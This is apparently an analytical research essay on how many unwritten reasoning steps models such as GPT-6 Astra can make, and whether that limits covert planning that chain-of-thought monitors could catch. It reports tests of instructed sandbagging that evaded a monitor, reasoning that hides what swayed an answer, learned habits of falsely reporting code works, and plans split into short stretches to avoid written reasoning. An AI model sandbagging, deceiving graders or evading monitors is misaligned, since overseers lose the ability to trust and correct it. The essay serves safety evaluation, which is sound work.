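| Family | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
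| Chains of remembered facts, *r* = 50% | Less than 2 hops | 2 hops, with filler | 4 lookups, on one chain |
| Lookups in the prompt, *r* = 50% | At least 4, with repeats | No result | At least 10 |
| Arithmetic, *r* = 50% | At least 5 operations, with repeats | At least 5 operations, with repeats | No comparable result |

The arithmetic entries assume that problems with five operations are no harder on average than the full set of problems with five to seven. The testers used different prompts and questions for several of the other entries, so the entries in each row are not strictly comparable. A proper profile would use the same nested chains for every model and report the counts at 30%, 50% and 80%. Graph search would need a count for each number of branches.

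Choosing the families is harder than filling in the table. A tester could divide remembered facts by the type of bridge entity, by how well known the facts are or by how often they appear together, and each division could reveal another difference. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* suggests working more systematically by rating each benchmark question on the level of its demands and checking that the questions cover a range of situations. For step counts, a tester could rate the obscurity of the facts, the number of possible values at each link and how much information the model has to hold at once, then see which ratings predict failure at a fixed number of steps.

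A profile also can't always rank one model above another. Opus 4 would be ahead of Opus 4.5 on one row and behind on another, and readers couldn't tell from the table alone which row matters more. A single summary number would lose little information if tests of many models showed that the rows nearly always rose together. But if models of similar overall ability often did well on different rows, as these two do, it would hide the differences that users of the count most need to know.

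## What can a step count say about hidden planning?

A step count can be evidence that a model could not do a particular piece of reasoning without writing it down. Nobody has measured how many steps a covert plan takes, so a step count can't yet show that a model's plans would appear in its text. A learned habit may take no new steps, and a model working through a long task gets a new forward pass for every token.

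### From a limit on steps to a visible plan

If a covert plan takes *n* dependent steps, and a model can make fewer than *n* without writing, it will have to write out some of the planning. A monitor, meaning a person or another model that reads the text, then has a chance to find it. Some researchers hope to rely on this argument, which works only if four things are true:

1. The plan takes at least *n* dependent steps at the time the model carries it out.
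2. The model can make fewer than *n* steps of that kind without writing.
3. The model has nowhere to keep an intermediate result except in readable reasoning.
4. A monitor that reads the written steps would recognise what they are for.

Balesni and colleagues warn that their models' failure with two invented facts could have been mistaken for a basic limit that would make monitoring highly reliable. Llama's partial success with one invented fact and one real one ruled out such a limit.

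OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, makes a similar argument without a number. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be "largely bounded" to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead refers to "lower reasoning tasks", which is less precise, because a model can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so the risk now covers a wider range of tasks.

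The required success rate matters more for hidden planning than in an ordinary test. Suppose a plan takes six steps and a model manages six unwritten steps only 1% of the time. Its capacity at *r* = 50% is below six, but in 500 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts are less independent, and a failed attempt might expose the model. Even so, a safety argument should use the number of steps that a model can hardly ever make, which is larger than the number it makes half the time.

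### How many steps would deception take?

Subramani has offered some guesses, in hops.

| Behaviour | Subramani's guess |
|---|---|
| Simple deliberate underperformance on a test | About 0 to 3 |
| Underperformance that people can't detect, even with many techniques | A moderate to high number |
| Copying itself out of its developer's control, or taking over | A lot |

No experiment supports these numbers. Subramani says he doesn't know how to do the more ambitious things himself, so he has no specific figure for them. He estimates that even GPT-5.6 Sol can make two to three hops, so if his first guess is right, a low hop count gives no protection against simple sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

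To test sandbagging, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. Both models could sandbag, so a difference in the number of steps they could make does not obviously explain why the monitor caught so many more of Sol's errors. OpenAI attributes the result to Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought reveals. Because the models were instructed to underperform, they also did not have to decide whether or why to do so, which could take further steps.

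The no-CoT tests that Ward and colleagues assembled include questions about strategic scheming. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra scored 92% on the questions with numerical answers and 85% on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 68% and 36%. Astra can therefore do at least some reasoning about schemes without a chain of thought. However, each set has only about 100 questions, and answering a question about a scheme is easier than thinking of one unprompted and carrying it out.

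A hop count also leaves out some of what makes a plan difficult. A planner may need to compare several options, predict how other people will react and prepare for things going wrong. In the graph-search experiments, the number of branches limited models separately from the number of steps, so a short plan with many alternatives could be harder than a longer one with an obvious route.

### Habits that need no plan

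Training can remove the steps that a behaviour would otherwise take. Suppose a model often gets a higher score in training when it reports that its code works, whether or not it has tested the code. A person trying to mislead the grader might reason that the grader won't run the code and that a confident report will pass, and so decide to write one. The model can learn to give the confident report directly, and it then misleads people without making any plan, written or unwritten.

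The experiments support this only by analogy, because neither involved deception. In one, a model tested by Balesni and colleagues probably learned a direct link between facts that appeared in the same document. In the other, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply without writing out the steps.

A test by OpenAI shows that something can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification, even when it was long. An opinion can sway a model without a long chain of steps, so a limit on unwritten steps would not force the model to mention the opinion.

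In the running-total experiments, models that had learned to skip their written steps did worse on unusual inputs. A model with a habit of misleading people might similarly need fresh reasoning when circumstances change. The argument from step counts is therefore stronger for a new and elaborate scheme than for misbehaviour that training has rewarded many times.

### Many tokens, many passes

A no-CoT test usually measures what a model can work out before the first token of its answer. A model acting as an agent may write thousands of tokens, each from another forward pass, and it also uses tools and reads the results. To fix a bug, for example, it can run a test, read the error message, open the right file and make a change. Each decision might take only two or three steps, although the whole job takes dozens.

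What matters is therefore the longest stretch of reasoning between visible outputs. If a plan breaks into stretches of *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₘ steps, with a visible action after each, a model with capacity *K* needs no written reasoning as long as

max(*n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₘ) ≤ *K*.

If a planning step were the same size as a hop, a 20-step plan made of five stretches of four steps would fit within Subramani's estimate for Astra. The model also doesn't have to store the whole plan if it can work out the next move again from the text so far. But if each stretch succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time, unless the model notices its failures and tries again.

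When OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy server, some of the successful attacks were multi-step sequences of tool calls with no written reasoning. A monitor with access to Astra's actions caught every successful attack, with or without written reasoning, so the actions can be evidence of a plan when it is spread over many of them.

Actions are more ambiguous when the misbehaviour is subtle. OpenAI notes that a model deliberately doing poor safety research may look exactly like one that isn't good at it. Written reasoning would help distinguish them, but a model may not need to write out its reasoning to do a bad job on purpose.

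### Would a monitor recognise the written steps?

The best evidence that necessary reasoning stays visible comes from a test in which OpenAI gave models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem to solve on the side. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it would have to reason in writing. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time. Another model, Sol, nearly always failed some of the problems, although it could solve them when they were its only task.

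This is good evidence that Astra can't conceal long reasoning in its text. It is weak evidence about plans that take a few dozen written tokens, because OpenAI left out problems that need so few. The monitor was also set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task. Planning to sabotage a program would stand out less, because it would involve the same files and technical terms as honest work on it.

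The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Astra also followed an instruction about the form of its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra's control over its chain of thought weakened considerably in longer reasoning, which again suggests that long plans are easier to monitor than short ones.

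Another problem is that outside testers often get only a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In AISI's longest simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

### Measuring in minutes

Hops describe only one kind of unwritten work. The no-CoT time horizon covers more kinds by measuring tasks in human working time.

Greenblatt estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on mathematics at 3.5 minutes. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's estimates for competition mathematics, which are 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that it had limited time for testing and that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a range of eight minutes to an hour on a broader set of tasks, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

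| Estimate | Model | Tasks | Horizon at *r* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | 15 minutes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 31 benchmarks and ten hypothetical ones | 19 minutes |

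By AISI's figures, Astra's horizon is nearly nine times as long as Sol's. Ward and colleagues had used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-CoT horizons might exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The broader estimate depends on the ten hypothetical benchmarks described earlier, on which the researchers gave Astra a score of zero. They assumed that each benchmark had 500 questions and that each question would take a human between two and 96 hours. They also repeated the calculation with different numbers and lengths, and the median results follow.

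| Hypothetical benchmarks added | Shortest takes 2 hours | Shortest takes 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |

With no hypothetical benchmarks added, the median is 7.2 hours. The number of hypothetical benchmarks affects the result more than their length does. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had almost perfected.

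The commenter who thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon objected that the fitted curve does not predict scores of zero on long tasks. If it did, adding the zeros would not have changed the estimate so much. He therefore asked what other evidence there was for assuming zeros. Given the existing results, he would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. If Astra did have a horizon, he thought it would probably be above eight minutes.

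One of the researchers replied that the curve is also uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right. Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, scoring 15% on KenKen and 31% on sudoku, so he thought it reasonable to assume it would fail completely on some much longer tasks. Adding only three benchmarks, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, would still bring the median down to an hour. He conceded that the method was "not super principled" and said the real remedy was longer tests.

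The reply makes it plausible that Astra would score zero on some long tasks, but the calculation assumes a zero on all the long tasks in a fair sample. The upper end of the range therefore depends heavily on this assumption. The lower end is more secure, since the 95% interval starts at 13 minutes without the hypothetical benchmarks and at eight minutes with them.

The mathematics results avoid this problem because Astra's scores on those questions vary enough to fit a curve. The fit gives a horizon of 15 minutes, while resampling the data gives a median of 24 minutes and an interval of 17 to 41. Together with AISI's figure, this is reasonable evidence for a horizon of tens of minutes in mathematics, unless Astra's training data included similar problems. The horizon may be much shorter for other tasks. Across the 16 benchmarks with usable results of their own, the median was two to three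 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure of three minutes. But that median leaves out the benchmarks that were easiest for Astra.

### Thirty minutes of mathematics and two minutes of facts

Astra often misses Subramani's multi-hop questions, which he thinks take an informed person under two minutes, but it solves about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 15 to 30 minutes. A single time horizon therefore can't describe its performance on both.

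The two kinds of question take time for different reasons. A person may spend most of a half-hour mathematics problem trying approaches that fail and doing arithmetic by hand. A model that has seen many similar problems may recognise a suitable approach immediately and do much of the arithmetic in parallel. The multi-hop question about Einstein's birthplace is quick for a person because each fact comes to mind easily, but the person can't use a fact until they have found the one before it. Human minutes measure all the work, whether or not it is serial, while hops count only a narrow kind of serial work.

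A commenter on the September estimate argued that even four minutes would be enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for long-term planning or for escaping from a moderately competent company, but called the trend extremely worrying. Both assume that a minute of planning is about as hard for a model as a minute of the test questions, which nobody has shown. Covert planning might resemble competition mathematics, where Astra is strong, or a chain of uncommon facts, where it fails after a few links.

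### Step counts as warning thresholds

A developer could set a limit, in steps or minutes, beyond which it would stop relying on reading a model's chain of thought. One advantage is that the tests are quick. AISI measured Astra's no-CoT horizon in a limited testing period but could not complete its tests of whether monitors could follow it during long tasks. A step count also measures ability rather than behaviour, so it can rise before anyone catches a model hiding something.

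The count may also serve as a warning of related changes. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased along with its no-CoT ability. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. By most of the estimates above, Astra would have counted as safe under a limit of six hops or one hour. Yet OpenAI had already found in tests that Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less than before. A lower limit would have been equally arbitrary without measuring how many steps misbehaviour takes.

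A threshold also gives developers and models ways to appear safe. Astra can underperform when told to, so a low score may not reflect its ability. A developer could train a model to answer badly without written reasoning, which might lower the count without removing the capacity. Outsiders may also find the count hard to check because OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning completely. However, the September testers got immediate answers at a low reasoning setting.

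People can misread a high count as well. AISI concluded that Astra's abilities could let it evade monitoring, and The Stack quotes a similar statement by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors or make any claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show a model is aligned. It has not said what the limit is or whether no-CoT ability will count towards it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later OpenAI safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Outsiders can't tell whether that change exceeds the limit, because OpenAI hasn't published it.

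A rise in the count between models is a more defensible trigger for further testing than a fixed threshold. The rise from Sol to Astra, in either hops or minutes, would justify testing directly whether monitors catch misbehaviour in realistic tasks before the developer relies on those monitors. The developer should run these tests even if the count is low or steady, because such a count can't rule out learned habits or plans spread over many short decisions.
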